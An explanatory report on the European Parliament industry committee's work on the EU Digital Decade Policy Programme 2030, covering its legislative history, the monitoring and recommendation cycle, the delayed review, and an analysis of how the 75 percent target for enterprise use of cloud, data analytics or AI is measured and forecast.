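# The European Parliament's industry committee and the EU's Digital Decade targets for AI, chips and computing

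## What is the Digital Decade programme, and what part did the industry committee play in it?

The Digital Decade Policy Programme 2030 (Decision (EU) 2022/2481) is a European Union law that sets twelve digital targets for skills, infrastructure, business and public services. One target concerns how many enterprises use cloud computing, big data or artificial intelligence (AI), and another concerns the Union's share of world production of advanced chips. The law requires the European Commission, the Union's executive, to report on progress every year, and requires member states to draw up national plans. It also provides a framework for joint digital projects between at least three countries, including a new kind of consortium that can own property and sign contracts in its own name.

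In the European Parliament, the Committee on Industry, Research and Energy (ITRE) was responsible for the proposal. Its rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's position and leads its negotiations, was Martina Dlabajová, a Czech member of the liberal Renew Europe group.

### The targets and whom they bind

Article 4 of the European Union's *Decision (EU) 2022/2481* (2022) groups the targets into four categories. All are due in 2030 except the target for a first quantum-accelerated computer, which was due in 2025.

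| Group | Targets for the Union as a whole |
|---|---|
| Skills | At least 80 percent of people aged 16 to 74 have basic digital skills; at least 20 million information and communications technology (ICT) specialists are in work |
| Infrastructure | Gigabit networks reach all fixed users, and wireless networks at least as good as 5G cover all populated areas; the Union makes at least 20 percent of the world's cutting-edge semiconductors by value; it has at least 10,000 climate-neutral, secure edge nodes (computing sites close to where data arises); it has its first computer with quantum acceleration |
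| Business | At least 75 percent of enterprises use cloud services, big data or AI; more than 90 percent of small and medium-sized firms reach a basic level of digital intensity, a score for how many technologies a firm uses; the number of unicorns, young companies worth over a billion dollars, at least doubles |
| Public services | All key public services are available online; all citizens have access to their electronic health records; all citizens have access to a secure electronic identity that every member state recognises |

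Article 4 obliges the EU's institutions and national governments to cooperate "with a view to achieving" the targets, so a country where 60 percent of adults have basic digital skills breaks no rule by falling short of 80. Governments do have procedural duties, such as supplying statistics and submitting a national roadmap of planned measures and expected progress. Companies have no duties under the targets. A furniture maker with fifty staff that never tries AI breaks no rule, even though it lowers the EU's figure.

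The programme's legal basis explains some of this restraint. The Commission based its proposal on Article 173(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows measures "in support of action taken in the Member States" to keep industry competitive.

### From the Digital Compass to the committee's vote

Like most EU laws, this one went through the ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission writes a proposal, which the elected Parliament and the Council of national ministers can each amend. It becomes law only when both approve the same text. According to the official summary reproduced on Parltrack, a website that gathers parliamentary records, Parliament decides "on an equal footing with the Council".

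A committee does Parliament's detailed work on a proposal. Its rapporteur drafts amendments, and the other political groups appoint shadow rapporteurs to follow the proposal and negotiate for them. Once the committee has voted on its report, negotiators from Parliament and the Council usually look for a compromise in informal talks, with the Commission taking part. The compromise then goes back to the committee and to the full Parliament.

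The Digital Decade began with the "Digital Compass", a policy paper without legal force that the European Commission published on 9 March 2021. It set out a vision for 2030 and a first version of the targets. The heads of state and government, meeting as the European Council, backed the idea on 25 March and asked for a swift review so that a programme could follow. The Commission presented that programme on 15 September 2021 in its draft law, *2030 Policy Programme “Path to the Digital Decade”* (2021).

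ITRE appointed Dlabajová as rapporteur on 9 November. The shadow rapporteurs were Ivan Štefanec for the centre-right European People's Party (EPP), Josianne Cutajar for the Socialists and Democrats, Jordi Solé for the Greens, Elena Lizzi for the far-right Identity and Democracy, Jessica Stegrud for the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and Marisa Matias for The Left. The committees on employment, the internal market and culture sent opinions, while the economic committee declined to give one.

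Dlabajová's draft followed on 3 March 2022. ITRE adopted its report on 17 May by 74 votes to 1 with 1 abstention, according to Agence Europe's *‘Dlabajová’ report on Path to the Digital Decade adopted* (2022), though the report's procedure page dates the vote to 16 May. Robert Roos of the ECR voted against and Stegrud, the ECR's shadow rapporteur, abstained, while five other ECR members voted in favour. According to IEU Monitoring, a separate vote to open negotiations with the Council passed by 74 to 0 with 2 abstentions.

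Business groups gave input before that vote. The committee's report, the European Parliament's *2030 Policy Programme “Path to the Digital Decade”* (2022), has an annex in which Dlabajová voluntarily listed those who had given her input. Eight of the ten entries are business or industry associations, among them BusinessEurope, SMEunited, the European Digital SME Alliance and the Wi-Fi Coalition. The other two are the Czech and Slovak governments' missions in Brussels. No trade union or consumer group is listed. The annex does not record what anyone asked for, so it is not evidence of who influenced which amendment. However, one added recital (a paragraph of the law's preamble) fits the interests of the wireless groups, because it says policy should treat Wi-Fi and satellite equally with fibre as ways to provide fast connections.

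### What the committee wanted and what survived

The Commission had proposed eight general objectives, which are broad aims alongside the numerical targets. ITRE's report had twelve, and the final law has eleven. The aim of resilience to cyberattacks passed from ITRE's report into the law almost word for word. So did the aim of making high-performance computing, cloud, quantum computing, AI and data networks work together so that businesses take them up.

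ITRE also wanted a thirteenth target, a competitive and sustainable European cloud infrastructure with high privacy standards by 2030. The final text includes this only as part of a general objective. The Commission must choose a key performance indicator, the statistic that measures progress, for each target but not for objectives, so the cloud goal has no indicator of its own.

The institutions also differed over a slogan. The Commission's draft used "digital sovereignty", which can suggest self-sufficiency. In the European Parliament's draft report (2022) of the same title, Dlabajová replaced it with "digital open strategic autonomy", and the committee kept her change. The final law uses "digital sovereignty in an open manner", which is close to what the European Council had called for in March 2021.

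The committee clearly strengthened one part of the programme's governance, the yearly report on the state of the Digital Decade. Under the Commission's proposal, the report "may" recommend measures to member states where progress is too slow. ITRE changed this to "shall" and added that the Commission must identify significant gaps. Both changes are in Article 6 of the final law.

ITRE failed to change how the indicators would be set. The Commission had proposed to set them by implementing act, a decision it takes under the supervision of a committee of national officials. ITRE wanted a delegated act instead, which would have let either Parliament or the Council block the Commission's choice within two months or revoke its power to make one. The final law kept the Commission's version. This matters because whoever chooses the indicators decides what officials count when they judge how close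 a target is.

ITRE also wanted Parliament to help set the projected trajectories, the paths that each indicator should follow to reach its target. In the final text, the Commission sets them with the member states and reports to Parliament and the Council afterwards. The committee's version had governments send changes in their roadmaps to Parliament as well as the Commission, and let Parliament's committee invite a government to explain them. Under the final text, the changes go only to the Commission. Parliament did secure a requirement that the Commission present the yearly report as well as submit it, and the Commission must inform Parliament about any formal dialogue with a country that has strayed from its path. The negotiations left Parliament with better information than the Commission had first offered, but hardly any say in how progress is measured.

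ITRE's proposals on small firms fared better, though the wording was softened. The committee proposed an objective of promoting "regulatory standards to ensure" that European companies, especially small ones, can compete fairly in global value chains. The law refers instead to a regulatory environment "to support the ability" of such companies to do so. The committee also included representatives of small firms among those whom governments must consult on their roadmaps, and Article 9 of the law does the same. The law omits a proposed rule that all of the Commission's meetings with interested parties must appear in the EU's transparency register, and instead requires the Commission to publish the outcome of its consultations.

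Some of the committee's changes were to the targets themselves. It loosened the target for 75 percent of businesses to use all three technologies, so that using "one or more" of them is enough, and the law keeps that wording. The Commission had wanted 80 percent of citizens to use a digital identity; ITRE asked for 100 percent to have access to one, and the law follows ITRE. The new figure is higher, but governments can reach it by offering the service, even if people don't use it. Several of the amendments that Parltrack lists would have added a milestone before 2030, requiring 70 percent of adults to have basic digital skills by 2025, but ITRE's report left them out.

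The central verb also weakened. The Commission's proposal had the institutions and member states "cooperate to achieve" the targets, and ITRE's report left this wording unchanged. The final text introduced the phrase "with a view to achieving", which describes an effort more than a result.

### The deal and the plenary debate

Parliament's negotiators reached an informal agreement with the Council on 14 July 2022, two weeks into Czechia's Council presidency. The European Parliament's *Digital roadmap 2030* reports that ITRE approved the agreement on 1 September by 64 votes to 1. The full Parliament debated the text on 24 November.

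Dlabajová presented the programme modestly, telling the chamber in Czech that it invented nothing new and worked with what already existed, according to the European Parliament's verbatim record, *Sanatarkat istuntoselostukset* (2022). She thought the targets were realistic because the member states had been part of the consultations, and she had personally insisted that small firms and start-ups take part as well as large companies. In her view, the greatest success of the negotiations was a workable way to combine money from the EU budget, national governments and private investors. She added that digitalisation must not burden businesses disproportionately. Her group, Renew Europe, had been less modest in May, when its *Digital decade policy programme* (2022) presented the file as "Renew Europe-led" and stressed its shared monitoring system.

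Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible, said the Union was setting concrete, measurable digital goals for the first time. Štefanec, for the EPP, wanted more private investment in networks and called the goals achievable. Cutajar welcomed the flexibility for countries with different starting points and asked that public services stay open to people who cannot get online. Lizzi also supported the text and pressed for money to retrain workers over fifty.

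Solé, one of the negotiators, gave the most specific criticism. He regretted that governments had refused even to let the Commission issue recommendations to countries that were not on track. The yearly report can still include recommended measures, but governments removed a further step that was in both the Commission's draft and ITRE's report. It would have let the Commission issue a separate recommendation to a country that had failed, without good reason, to act on the first advice. This recommendation would not have been binding either, but a country that refused to follow it would have had to publish its reasons.

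His other complaint was about "fair share", the idea that large online platforms should help pay for the telecoms networks that carry their traffic. Solé blamed some big member states for an indirect reference to it in the final text. But ITRE's own report had already called on "all market actors" to contribute to public goods, services and infrastructures. The final recital changed this to a "fair and proportionate contribution".

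Other speakers doubted the targets themselves. David Cormand, also a Green, asked where the figure of 90 percent of small firms had come from, and argued that a strategy should start from what people need and from the environmental cost of the equipment. Johan Nissinen of the ECR liked the aim of digital development but feared it would fail, because he saw fine words and very ambitious goals but no effective strategy. Sandra Pereira of The Left objected that the digital single market favours multinationals over small companies. She also opposed tying national roadmaps to the European Semester, the EU's yearly review of national economic policies. Cormand's question was fair, since neither Breton nor Dlabajová had explained in their opening speeches how the numbers were chosen.

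Parliament still approved the text the same day, by 522 votes to 29 with 25 abstentions. The Council then agreed to it, and the law is dated 14 December 2022. It entered into force on 8 January 2023, according to EU Monitor's *Decision 2022/2481* (2022), and the member states had until 9 October 2023 to submit their first roadmaps.

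## How is progress checked, and what happens when a country falls behind?

Articles 5 to 8 of *Decision (EU) 2022/2481 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) set up a monitoring cycle. Every year, the Commission measures progress against a planned path and publishes a report with recommendations. Governments respond every second year by revising their national roadmaps. If a country deviates far from its own planned path, it and the Commission can open a formal dialogue.

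### From statistics to recommendations

Checks on progress start with the Digital Economy and Society Index (DESI), a yearly set of digital statistics for the Union and each member state. Governments must supply the data, split by gender and region where possible. Most figures come from official EU surveys. The Commission fills gaps with separate studies, for example on broadband coverage and electronic health records.

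The Commission sets a key performance indicator (KPI) for each target through implementing acts. The Digital Decade Committee, made up of national officials, supervises this step. The Digital Decade Board, a separate group of national experts, advises the Commission on the whole programme.

The choice of indicator can make a target look closer than it is. The law calls for wireless networks that perform at least as well as 5G in all populated areas, but the indicator counts any area with a 5G signal, regardless of performance. By that measure, coverage reached 96.8 percent in 2025. In a footnote to the European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2026* (2026), officials acknowledge that the indicator does not reflect quality of service, which is why they call the result "basic 5G".

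The Commission and the member states also draw a projected trajectory for each target, using past data where they exist, because a single year's figure does not show whether the EU is on course. The European Commission's *Communication establishing the Union-level projected trajectories for the digital targets* sets out the EU-level trajectories, and governments draw national ones for the targets they can measure nationally. The share of people with basic digital skills, for example, rose from 53.9 percent in 2021 to 60.4 percent in 2025. The Commission forecasts 68 percent for 2030 and does not expect the EU to reach the 80 percent target until 2037.

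The yearly report combines the indicators and the paths. Where progress is too slow, the Commission must recommend measures to the countries concerned and tell governments what it intends to recommend before publishing. The recommendations are based on slightly old figures, since the 2026 edition of DESI describes 2025.

### What a government has to do in reply

Within two months of the report, the Commission and each government must try to discuss the government's first reactions. Every second year, governments with gaps to close must also submit changes to their roadmaps, taking "utmost account" of the recommendations. A government that thinks its roadmap needs no change can leave it unchanged but must tell the Commission why. A government can also ask other member states to review and comment on its plans.

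Luxembourg, for example, received Commission recommendations ranging from the use of advanced technology and better networks to cybersecurity, digital skills, health services, the courts and the environment. On 2 December 2026 the government announced that it had submitted a revised roadmap, according to Chronicle.lu's *Luxembourg Submits Revised Digital Roadmap with 44 New Measures to European Commission* (2026). The 44 new measures include academies for AI, cybersecurity and quantum computing, and support for the people most at risk of digital exclusion. An addendum sets out the government's response to the recommendations. The Commission will assess both documents, and Luxembourg's next revision is due in 2028.

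That schedule leaves little time to correct a failing measure. A measure announced in December 2026 can hardly affect the statistics before 2027, and if DESI keeps its present delay, the Commission will publish the 2027 figures in 2028. If an academy turns out to attract few students, Luxembourg will then have about two years left to try something else.

If a country departs significantly or continuously from its national trajectory, its government or the Commission may open a structured dialogue to help the country adjust its roadmap. The dialogue starts from an analysis of how the country's delay affects the Union's chances of reaching its targets. It ends in "mutually agreed conclusions", which the government must take into account in what it does next.

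The Commission cannot impose a remedy in this last step, because the government has to agree to the conclusions. The government also draws up the national trajectory. A country that planned for 65 percent of its people to have basic digital skills by 2030 could keep to its trajectory and still finish 15 points below the EU target. The Commission can criticise such a plan as unambitious in its yearly recommendations, but the country has not deviated from its trajectory. In its 2026 communication, the Commission describes the Board's work at some length but mentions no structured dialogue with any country.

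### Four yearly reports

The Commission has completed the reporting part of the cycle four times, starting with its *2023 Report on the state of the Digital Decade* (2023). According to the Digital Decade Board's *A common orientation for the Review of the Digital Decade Policy Programme* (2026), the 2023 report estimated that meeting the programme's aims in full could unlock €2.8 trillion, or 21 percent of the EU economy. The Commission's 2026 communication gives a much lower figure, a gain of up to 1.8 percent of GDP. The two estimates may not measure the same thing, but they differ so much that neither is a safe guide to what the targets are worth.

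According to the Board, the Commission's second report, in 2024, confirmed that there were problems in interpreting the data and that the indicators needed updating to reflect developments in AI, cybersecurity and sustainability. The report also mapped how much EU money was going towards the targets, and the Commission repeated this mapping in 2025.

Agence Europe's *Europe’s digital decade* (2025) describes the third report, of 16 June 2025, as a halfway review meant to prepare a revision of the programme in 2026. The Commission now treated some targets as outdated and wanted the programme to cover digital sovereignty, cybersecurity and the environmental effects of technology.

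The Commission used its fourth report, of 17 June 2026, to argue for where funds should go as well as to track progress. In its press release, *2026 State of the Digital Decade report shows progress* (2026), the Commission says the report goes "beyond stocktaking" to name the reforms and investments that should come first, partly to guide spending under the EU's next long-term budget.

### How far governments have complied

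The Commission made 186 recommendations to individual countries in 2025. A year later it judged that governments had addressed 64 percent of them. They had made significant policy changes on 11 percent and "some changes", through new measures, on another 53 percent. Nineteen of the 27 countries had addressed at least half of their recommendations.

The headline figure therefore makes the result look better than it is. On its web page for the *2026 State of the Digital Decade package* (2026), the European Commission reports that 64 percent of the recommendations "have already been addressed" but does not say how few of them led to significant change.

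The compliance rate is also a poor guide to whether the EU will meet its targets. In its separate check of EU-level recommendations, the Commission found particularly strong advances on ICT specialists. Yet in the same communication it describes progress towards the ICT specialists target as stagnant. The EU had 10.5 million specialists in 2025, little more than half of the 20 million it wants by 2030. The Commission says policy efforts have not yet taken effect, which is plausible, since a student who starts a computing degree in 2025 will not join the workforce for some years.

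Together, the roadmaps list 1,934 measures worth €289.3 billion, of which €205.9 billion comes from public budgets. But this spending does not guarantee enough progress. Governments have committed about €24 billion and 349 measures to basic digital skills, yet the Commission expects the EU to reach that target seven years late. The Commission attributes this to much of the effort running through schools and workplaces, while the people who most lack these skills, such as older people and those with little formal education, have the least contact with either.

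Nearly half of the public budget for the roadmap measures ends by the close of 2026, and 58 percent by the end of 2027, mainly because the Recovery and Resilience Facility is ending. This EU pandemic recovery fund set aside about €133 billion for digital measures. The next long-term budget starts in 2028, and the Commission fears a gap of one to two years before its new funds are operating. It has promised to look for a way to bridge this gap, but until it finds one, some governments may lack the money to carry out their plans.

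### Is this enforcement?

The Digital Decade decision provides no fine for a country that misses a target or ignores a recommendation. The procedural duties are firmer. A government that refused to submit a roadmap would be in breach of EU law, and the Commission could take it to the Court of Justice, as it can over other breaches. The preamble also cites the duty of sincere cooperation, a treaty rule that requires EU institutions and member states to help each other carry out their tasks. It adds that governments should follow up the Commission's calls for cooperation "appropriately", especially when they are well off track. This gives the Commission grounds to insist that a government respond, but hardly to insist on a particular policy.

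There are good reasons for such a light system. The targets apply to the Union as a whole, and countries have different starting points and strengths, so it would make no sense to fine every country without an advanced chip factory. Many of the targets depend on choices that governments can influence but don't control, such as whether a small firm moves its accounts to the cloud. Penalties could also give governments a reason to promise less, since they draw up their own trajectories.

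The Board's members make a related argument from experience, reporting overlapping duties, clashing timetables and frequent changes to the indicators. In several cases, they write, the work of reporting and coordination "outweighs the practical benefits for national policymaking". They would rather let governments base their roadmaps on existing national strategies, report each fact only once, and learn from other countries through study visits and peer reviews. The members represent the governments under review, so their preference for advice over pressure is unsurprising. But their complaint about changing indicators is serious, because a country cannot plan a path to 2030 if the measure keeps changing.

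Critics can point out that about a third of the 2025 recommendations went unaddressed, and that the only consequence under the law is a poor assessment in the next report. Bad publicity works only if voters, journalists or members of parliament notice it, and few people are likely to read a country report on fibre coverage. Governments also removed a step from the Commission's 2021 draft that could have made a country publish its reasons for leaving its roadmap unchanged. Under the final law, the country gives those reasons only to the Commission.

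Even the procedural duties seem to have limited effect. Article 9 requires governments to consult regional and local representatives on their roadmaps. In 2026 the Commission found that local and regional authorities were "not systematically involved" in drawing up or updating the roadmaps. It promised to strengthen their role when it reviews the programme.

On balance, the cycle relies on monitoring and persuasion, and governments respond to it more often than they change their policies.

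EU funding could strengthen the Commission's Digital Decade recommendations by giving governments a practical reason to choose digital projects that follow them. In July 2025 the Commission proposed a budget for 2028 to 2034 in which each country would receive much of its EU funding through a National and Regional Partnership Plan. Under the proposal, measures funded through these plans should help carry out the recommendations, and digital investments from a new European Competitiveness Fund should address the gaps that the yearly reports identify.

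The link would still be a weaker tool than a fine. The Commission says it would guide how the money is used, but does not mention taking funds away from a country that misses a target. The recovery fund offers a model for a stricter link, because it ties money to results and its plans contain some 2,500 digital milestones and targets. Negotiations on the new budget are still under way. The Board stressed in June that member states had not approved the new funding structure, including how it would connect to the programme.

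### What Parliament can do

Parliament receives the yearly reports and other updates but takes no decisions in the monitoring cycle. The Commission presented the first report to the industry committee (ITRE) on 7 December 2023. Members can question officials at such meetings, but they cannot change a recommendation or send back a weak roadmap.

ITRE can also raise the subject on its own initiative. In its June 2025 report on technological sovereignty, the committee warned that the EU may miss some of its targets. Such a report has no legal force, but it is useful because it puts on record a warning from outside the Commission and the national governments, which together write the plans, supply the data and judge the progress.

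Parliament would regain real power if the review led the Commission to propose changing the targets. That would take a new law, which Parliament could amend or reject, as it could in 2022.

### The review and the new roadmaps

Article 4(2) required the Commission to review the targets and their definitions by 30 June 2026. The Commission must also report the outcome to Parliament and the Council, and propose new legislation if it thinks the targets need to change.

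When the Commission called for evidence on whether the targets still suited current technology, it planned to hold the formal review in 2026, CADE reported. It asked the Board for an opinion in September 2025. National ministers adopted conclusions in December, after a draft that described the EU as already "behind on its 2030 digital transition targets", according to Agence Europe's *EU Council wants to see a pragmatic but targeted revision*. Open Future, a civil society group, recalled in its *Response to the Review of the Digital Decade Policy Programme* (2026) its earlier warning that the targets seemed to assume that technological progress would solve social problems by itself. It welcomed the Commission's plan to align the programme with wider policy aims.

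The review date then slipped. In its communication of 17 June 2026, the Commission scheduled the review for "later in 2026", which would miss the deadline unless the review took place within two weeks. Its web page on the same package gives 2027. Trade press reports that day also gave 2027, including *EU digital policy targets set for overhaul to embrace competitiveness, security* (Tar, 2026). When the Board signed its opinion on 27 June, three days before the deadline, it was still inviting the Commission to prepare the review report.

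The European Commission writes in its *Commission work programme 2027* (2026), dated 4 November, that it "will review the digital decade targets" and propose a broader digital package. The Commission, which reports every year on whether others are on schedule, has therefore missed its own legal deadline, and the targets of 2022 remain in force.

The aims of the review are clearer than its date. The Commission intends to "modernise, simplify and extend" the programme beyond 2030, according to an announcement reproduced in Europalov's *Digital Decade* (2026). The Board wants to extend it to at least 2035 and add a target for cybersecurity. It also wants any new target to be justified under a "one-in, one-out" approach, to keep the list from growing.

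Meanwhile, all member states still have to update their roadmaps by December 2026 under the old timetable, and the Commission will report on the combined result in 2027. Luxembourg has already submitted its version. The timing is unfortunate because governments are committing money and measures to targets that the Commission may propose to change within months, and the next regular revision of the roadmaps is not due until 2028.

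## What does the 75 percent target for cloud, data and AI require, and how close is it?

The law sets a target for at least 75 percent of EU enterprises to use cloud computing, big data or AI by 2030, and a firm that uses any one of the three counts. The EU is fairly close to the target. The share was 63.2 percent in 2025, according to the annex to the European Commission's 2026 report, and the Commission forecasts 71.5 percent for 2030. The Commission also measures the use of AI alone against 75 percent, although the law sets no such target, and on that measure the EU is far behind, at 20.0 percent.

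### From "and" to "one or more"

The Digital Compass of March 2021 called for 75 percent of enterprises to take up cloud computing services, big data and AI. The "and" meant that a firm had to use all three. In its draft law that September, the Commission put the three technologies in a list after the words "have taken up", which still reads most naturally as requiring all of them.

Dlabajová changed this in her draft report for the European Parliament (2022) by adding "one or more of the following, in line with their business operations" before the list. ITRE's final report for the European Parliament (2022) kept the wording, and the Parliament and Council adopted it unchanged in Article 4(1)(3)(a).

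Her amendment has no written justification, but its second half suggests one. A hotel with fifteen staff may save time by moving its accounts to the cloud but have no use for big data. Under the Compass wording, that hotel would not have counted toward the 75 percent target.

The change made the target much easier to meet. Only 20.0 percent of enterprises used AI in 2025, so at most 20.0 percent can have used all three technologies.

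### What the survey counts

The figures come from a yearly survey of businesses by Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2023/1353* (2023), which sets the key performance indicators, defines cloud, big data and AI separately.

To count toward the cloud target, a firm must use at least one service from a list that includes accounting software, customer management, security software and database hosting. E-mail and file storage are not on the list. About 53 percent of firms paid for some kind of cloud service in 2025, but only 46.7 percent bought one on the list.

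The test for data has become easier to meet. The law refers to "big data", but since 2024 the Commission has counted every firm that performs data analytics, whether it does the work itself or pays someone else. The European Commission's *DESI 2026 methodological note* (2026) states in a footnote that this covers a broader set of technologies than the old indicator. A chain of three shoe shops that searches its sales records for patterns can now count, even if it has little data.

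A company counts as using AI if it uses at least one AI technology. The European Commission's *State of the Digital Decade 2024* (2024) lists text mining, speech recognition, language generation, machine learning, image recognition, automated office routines and self-driving vehicles as examples. The indicator does not measure how many employees use the technology, how often, or for what purpose.

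The survey also leaves out businesses with fewer than ten people, which make up most European businesses, because data on them are lacking for almost all member states, according to a European Commission note on a related index. Yet the target in Article 4 applies to "Union enterprises" and sets no minimum size. Cloud use rises with firm size, so the share across all enterprises is probably below 63.2 percent.

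The 2023 decision has no indicator for firms that use "one or more" of the technologies, although the law had contained those words for six months. The European Commission's *DESI 2024 Methodological note* (2024) added a combined indicator for "AI or Cloud or Data Analytics", and the Commission's report of that year put the first result, for 2023, at 54.6 percent. The Commission's 2026 methodological note matches the law by listing the 75 percent target beside only the combined indicator, not the other three.

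### Why the separate rates cannot settle the matter

In 2025, 46.7 percent of enterprises used cloud services that count toward the target, 39.9 percent used data analytics and 20.0 percent used AI. If every firm that used AI or analytics also used the cloud, the share using at least one of the three would be 46.7 percent. If the three groups overlapped as little as possible, it would be 100 percent, because the rates add up to more than 100. The share could therefore be anywhere from 28 points below the 75 percent target to 25 points above it.

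The groups of users overlap. The three separate rates add up to about 1.7 times the combined rate of 63.2 percent, so companies that have taken up at least one of these technologies have taken up about 1.7 of them on average.

The annex to the European Commission's 2026 report nevertheless compares all four rates with 75 percent:

| Indicator | 2023 | 2025 | Forecast for 2030 | When the Commission expects 75 percent |
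|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of the three | 54.7% | 63.2% | 71.5% | 2033 |
| Cloud computing | 39.0% | 46.7% | 60.6% | 2040 at the earliest |
| Data analytics | 33.3% | 39.9% | 51.9% | 2047 |
| AI | 8.0% | 20.0% | 54.3% | 2035 at the earliest |

Only the first row measures progress toward the target in Article 4. The other three would matter under the Compass wording, which called for 75 percent of firms to use all three technologies, and therefore for at least 75 percent to use each one. In effect, the Commission is still measuring the EU against that earlier goal, which Dlabajová's amendment replaced.

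The Commission probably gave each indicator the same end point because, when it drew up its projected trajectories in 2023, it had three indicators, no combined data and only one number in the law. It kept the three separate end points even after the combined rate existed. As a result, the annex describes AI uptake as "below the Digital Decade target" and puts it at about half of its ideal 2025 level of 39.1 percent. A few paragraphs earlier, the annex reports that the combined rate "aligns perfectly" with its own ideal path.

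A reader who sees only the headline figures could easily mistake the AI rate for the official measure. The public summary of the European Commission's *2026 state digital decade package* (2026) gives the rates for cloud, analytics and AI separately. The main text of the 2026 report includes a table of four years of progress, with rows for cloud and AI but none for the combined rate. The table may omit the combined rate because that series starts only in 2023.

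The Commission could point to a recital in the law under which the definitions attached to the targets "do not constitute precedents" for the indicators. This gives it some freedom in how it measures cloud or AI, but hardly allows it to turn "one or more" into "each", because a recital cannot override an article. The Commission also doesn't need that reading to promote AI. One of the law's general objectives is to encourage businesses to adopt AI and other digital infrastructure, and the yearly recommendations may address objectives as well as targets. The Commission could therefore tell a government that too few of its firms use AI without suggesting that the law requires 75 percent of them to do so.

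### Will the EU reach 75 percent by 2030?

The Commission's forecast for the combined measure looks cautious. The share rose by 8.5 points between 2023 and 2025, and the Commission expects a slightly smaller gain over the next five years. If the share kept rising by about 4.3 points a year, the EU would pass 75 percent in 2028. It needs about 2.4 points a year to reach the target in 2030.

Uptake may slow, because the firms that still use none of the three technologies are likely to be those with the least interest, money or skill. The Commission's model therefore assumes an S-shaped curve, in which uptake starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off. The model has only two measurements of the combined rate, so the Commission bases the curve's speed on the past spread of cloud computing. Between the 2024 and 2026 reports, the cloud forecast for 2030 fell from 64.4 to 60.6 percent, and the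 combined forecast fell from 72.3 to 71.5 percent even though AI use more than doubled.

The forecasts are also somewhat hard to reconcile, because AI use is expected to rise by 34 points by 2030 and the combined rate by only 8. Unless many firms give up these technologies, at least 26 points of the rise in AI use would have to come from firms that already use cloud services or analytics. This is possible, because AI is easier to add when a firm's data is well organised. But a small firm can also start with a chatbot and no other advanced technology, and every firm that does so raises the combined rate. The EU has a better chance of meeting the legal target on time than the official forecast implies.

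AI alone is harder to predict. Use rose from 7.7 percent of enterprises in 2021 to 20.0 percent in 2025, and nearly all of that growth came in the last two years. Simple calculations, which are illustrations and not forecasts, show how much depends on the period chosen:

- The average gain since 2021, about 3 points a year, would lead to roughly 35 percent in 2030.
- The latest yearly gain, 6.5 points, would lead to about 52 percent.
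- Growth of 48 percent every year, the rate between 2024 and 2025, would take AI use past 75 percent in 2029.

The third path cannot continue to 2030, since it would put AI in more than 100 percent of firms. Growth in percentage terms has already slowed from 67 percent in 2024. The Commission's figure of 54.3 percent is close to the second path and is based on gains of nearly 7 points a year. Reaching 75 percent would take gains of 11 points a year, well above any annual gain the survey has recorded.

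The Commission's record gives little reason to trust any single projection. In 2024 the European Commission projected that 16.8 percent of enterprises would use AI in 2030 if nothing further was done, but the actual rate passed that level in 2025. The model had only two data points for AI, from 2021 and 2023, and based its growth rate on the earlier spread of big data. Both points predate most firms' first trials of generative AI, which produces text and images. The Commission did call such projections a conservative lower bound, but actual AI use passed this one within about a year, so it was of little use for planning. The Commission's projection for small and medium-sized firms was also too low. It projected that 67.5 percent would reach the basic level of digital intensity in 2030, and 71.4 percent had done so by 2025.

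### Which firms lag behind, and why

Larger firms are more likely to use cloud services. In 2025, 46 percent of all small and medium-sized firms used them, according to the European Commission. The figure was 60 percent for those with 50 to 249 employees and 78 percent for large firms. Large firms are also well ahead in using AI, though adoption is speeding up among smaller ones.

The gap between countries is wider still. In Finland, 72 percent of small and medium-sized firms use the cloud, while in Romania, Greece and Bulgaria fewer than 25 percent do. These Finnish firms could come close to 75 percent even if none of them used AI. In Romania, wider use of almost any of the three technologies would bring a large gain, and cloud accounting may be an easier first step than AI.

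Among firms that considered AI but did not adopt it, the most common reason given to Eurostat was lack of expertise (71 percent), followed by uncertainty about the legal consequences (53 percent) and worries about data protection and privacy (49 percent). The Commission adds that small firms often struggle with poor or scattered data, incompatible systems and doubts about whether the investment will pay off.

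The Commission concludes from this evidence that a lack of basic awareness of AI is no longer the main obstacle for small firms. The Eurostat answers cannot support that conclusion, because they come only from firms that had already considered using AI. Firms that have never considered it may need a demonstration more than legal or data engineering help.

Governments have responded mainly with training and advice. Their roadmaps contain 199 measures for cloud, data and AI, worth €10.9 billion, or 3.8 percent of the total budget. About 34 of these measures, worth €1.4 billion, are specifically for AI. They concentrate on building skills and other capabilities, which addresses the most common complaint. The EU also supports a network of European Digital Innovation Hubs, local centres where a firm can test a technology before paying for it.

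Governments have done less about legal uncertainty. The EU's AI Act requires each member country to name authorities to check that AI systems follow the rules. By 27 April 2026, the Commission knew of only ten countries that had done so. Firms in the other countries may not know whom to ask whether their plans are legal. Clearer guidance would cost little compared with most of the measures in the roadmaps, and it would help cautious firms most.

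One worry about cloud services is that firms will find it hard to switch providers. Data Act rules that took effect in September 2025 are meant to make switching easier. For data analytics, the Commission blames a shortage of good datasets and the EU's own many data rules, which overlap and are applied differently across countries, raising costs for small firms in particular.

### Is uptake worth targeting?

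The economic argument for the target starts with productivity. Output per worker is almost 20 percent lower in the EU than in the United States, and the European Commission attributes this mainly to weaknesses in producing and adopting digital technology. If only large firms in rich regions use good digital tools, most of the economy gains little. A target for uptake gives governments a reason to help the firms that would otherwise be the last to adopt these tools.

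This argument supports wider use of technology, but it does not show that 75 percent is the right level or that counting users is the right measure. Part of the American lead comes from making digital technology, and European firms do not close that part of the gap by subscribing to American chatbots. Productive firms also have more money and staff to spare for new tools, so it is hard to tell whether the tools made them productive.

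A more serious problem is that the indicator counts an engineering company where one assistant uses AI to transcribe meetings the same as one that has rebuilt its production line around machine learning. Much of the recent growth may be closer to the first case. The most common use in 2025 was analysing written language (11.8 percent of enterprises), followed by generating images, video or audio (9.5 percent) and producing written or spoken language (8.8 percent).

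A study by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which the European Commission cites in its annex, found the same pattern in factories. The share of manufacturers using AI rose from 7 percent in 2021 to 11 percent in 2024, but they used it mostly for language and administrative tasks. Fewer used it for work closer to production, such as checking products by image or improving a process with machine learning. In public transport and logistics, many projects were still pilots. An industrial economy might expect the largest gains from these uses, but the headline adoption rate could double without any change in them.

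The AI rate also doesn't measure whether firms use AI safely. It counts a firm that feeds customer records into a chatbot without checking the rules, but not one that is still waiting for legal advice before using AI. The Commission has added a DESI indicator for firms that apply at least five of eleven computer security measures. This is useful, but it covers protection against attacks and doesn't measure whether anyone checks an AI system's mistakes.

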